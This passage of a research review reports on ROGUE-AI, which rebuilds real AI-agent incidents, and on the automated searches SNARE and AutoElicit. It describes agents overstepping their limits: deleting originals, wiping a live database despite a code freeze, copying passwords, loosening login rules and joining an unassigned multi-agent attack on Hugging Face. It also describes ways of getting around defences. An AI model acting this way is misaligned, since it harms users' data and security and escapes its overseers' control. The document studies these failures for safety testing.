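| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
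| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

Wang and colleagues stress that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injections for all five models, although the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was one percentage point. Malicious tools and packages caused far more harm than either. When all attacks are combined, incidents without an attacker had the higher rate of harm for only two of the five models, so the rebuilds don't show that accidents are the greater danger overall.

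Testing only for injections can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no harm in 138 sessions with hostile instructions, so it would have had a perfect score on such a test, but it did harm in about a quarter of the sessions with no attacker.

These rates come from a simple harness that the researchers wrote. They also ran ten of the replications in two real products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with approval prompts switched off. Each product did harm in three of 30 sessions, all in the same replication. That replication involved Apple's iCloud, which can move files online and leave empty placeholders on the computer. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the Replit replication, both products stopped to ask for permission. The same models did harm about as often in the simple harness (three and four of 30 sessions), but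 ten replications are too few to show that the harness makes no difference.

### Which defences worked?

About half of the replications also ran with defences, which the researchers took from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes. For some, they then tried to get around the defence by causing the same harm in a different way. These are the totals for all five models:

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions when the researchers tried to get around it |
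|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, or labels on untrusted text | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Limits on tools, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from and where it is going | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The table does not rank the defences fairly, because each ran on a different set of replications, some of which may have caused no harm even without a defence. User confirmation also had an unrealistic advantage, because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. The real testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts usually approved the dangerous command. Confirmation can also keep agents from finishing their tasks. With it, GPT-5.6-luna finished only seven of 27, although the other four models finished 17 to 22.

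Limits on tools often failed because they checked what an action looked like instead of what it did. One check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but missed the same balances in an attachment. Checking a tool's exact contents worked much better. In a rebuilt attack that altered a tool after the user had approved it, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when the harness compared a fingerprint of the tool's description at every use.

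Filters for injected instructions could not have helped in the 48 replications without an attacker, because those replications contained no injected instructions. In the Replit rebuild, the request is genuine, the README accurately says that the tests share the live database, and the tests belong to the project. Even if a filter classified all of this text correctly, the records would still be lost.

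Warnings about the hazard itself did help. The researchers took the replications in which each model had failed most often, where harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after every tool output. When the note described only the hazard, harm occurred in 58% to 82% of sessions. When it also described the consequence, such as that the tests would wipe the live database, harm fell to one in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. A neutral note of the same length had little effect, which suggests that the warnings helped because of their content rather than the interruption.

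Reminders of the rules were much less effective. When the user's message repeated a rule such as the code freeze, harm stayed at 67% to 80%. Providing a safe way to do the job, such as a second test command that used a temporary database, also made little difference unless the user mentioned it.

People can only write warnings about hazards they already know about, and a developer who knew that the tests used the live database would do better to give the tests their own database. The warnings are therefore most useful as evidence of why agents fail. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a tool output had already shown the hazard, but the agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164. But recognizing hazards better won't prevent every failure. In 22 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 49 harmful sessions, no change the researchers tried cut the harm in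 half, not even a warning right before the harmful step.

### What can a rebuild get wrong?

Rebuilding an incident accurately depends on the report of it, and public reports leave out much of what an investigator needs. Incident databases rely on public information, so they usually lack the agent's written reasoning and other sensitive records (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents, and for nine of them the reports don't show whether the agent could have finished its task within its limits. A rebuild needs that detail because an agent might break a rule only when it has no permitted way to finish the task.

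The builder has to fill such gaps, and one sentence can change the result. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was allowed to do. It took unauthorised actions in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. A builder who added such a statement to a rebuild could therefore hide a real hazard. ROGUE-AI has a check for added rules and hints, which caught 66 of the 80 that the researchers planted.

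The AI agents that do most of the building and reviewing may make the same kinds of mistake as the agents they test. To guard against this, ROGUE-AI doesn't let any agent review its own work, and it uses a program to determine whether harm occurred. In one trial, the reviews and automatic checks rejected all eight builds with known faults, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. Some faults still got through. In seven of the replications that caused harm, the control differed from the incident in more than the hazard.

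In one check, a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were almost the same, at 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But the two versions agreed in only six of the 11 cases on whether the incident would happen again. Each version had only about three sessions, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. The overall rates are more trustworthy than the result for any single incident.

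Some incidents can be rebuilt only in part. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in security tests when some of them began sharing messages on a board that nobody had assigned to them. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ROGUE-AI recreated only the first step, with 70 agents, 35 of which lacked a key they needed. Of those 35, 11 posted requests for help when a settings file listed a message board, but none of the 70 posted when the file listed a read-only site instead. In the real incident, the escape that followed depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems, which the researchers could not reproduce offline.

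More detailed incident reports would make rebuilds more accurate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a hijacked agent should record, including the agent's memory, permissions, tool calls and software versions. These records can expose private data, and attackers may target the systems that store them.

Even with perfect reports, this method can find only hazards that have already caused harm or that someone has already demonstrated, and only if the case became public. The finished replications are also a fixed test set, so developers could eventually train on them. For now they are a cheap way to check a new model, at $0.54 to $47 for a full run. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, it did harm in 12% of the sessions with a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same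 cases. That test covered only 63 of the 108 replications, mainly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of the others.

### Could an automated search find these hazards first?

When no attacker supplies a goal, the tester has to decide in advance what counts as harm. The user's request must also stay innocent, because otherwise the search could succeed with a request to cause the damage.

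Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, built a search of this kind for coding agents. It covers 24 ways of overstepping, such as using credentials the task doesn't need, and five ways of giving or withholding permission, from saying nothing to an explicit ban. For each of the 120 combinations, SNARE keeps an estimate of how often the agent oversteps, which on average equals:

(runs in which the agent overstepped + 1) / (all runs + 2)

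A combination that has never run starts with an estimate of 1/2, and one that failed in three of four runs has an estimate of 4/6, or about 67%. SNARE mostly picks combinations with high estimates, with enough randomness to also pick some less-tested ones, and tries each of the 24 kinds at least 15 times.

In SNARE's 10,000 runs across four harnesses and five models, agents overstepped 19.5% of the time. In one scenario, the user asked only to move an old database to a new format, and agents in all four harnesses copied the live database's password into a file. The rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% depending on the harness and model, and the harness explained more of the variation than the model. ROGUE-AI ran nearly all its tests in one harness, so it could have missed much of this variation. SNARE's rates don't describe everyday work, because its search selects scenarios that cause trouble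 and adds pressure to them.

Across 12 pairings of harness and model, SNARE found overstepping in 22.1% of runs, while the fixed test set from *Overeager Coding Agents* found it in 9.8%. This difference is weak evidence for adaptive search. SNARE also counts any file the agent adds or removes without being asked, which the earlier test did not. Three pairings, all with the open-source agent OpenHands, account for about 86% of the net increase. The rate also didn't rise as SNARE learned which scenarios caused trouble, so learning probably contributed little.

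Agents that work through a screen provide better evidence. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoElicit, which proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during an ordinary task and rewords the request up to ten times, using the results of each attempt. Other models check that the request stays realistic and innocent. In one case, a user asked for an account with limited access, and the agent loosened the login rules for the whole machine.

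Claude Haiku 4.5 did no harm in five tries at each original task, but AutoElicit got it to do harm using 61% to 73% of its starting points, depending on the type of task. A language model judged these results, and people who checked a sample of the successes confirmed 79.5% of them. Most of the successes required rewording, so feedback helped this search.

Automated search can find failures that need no attacker, including some that nobody has reported. AutoElicit shows which requests lead to harm, but it doesn't test which part of the environment made the harm possible. A matched control could test this for each new failure by removing the suspected hazard and running the same request again to see whether the harm stops.
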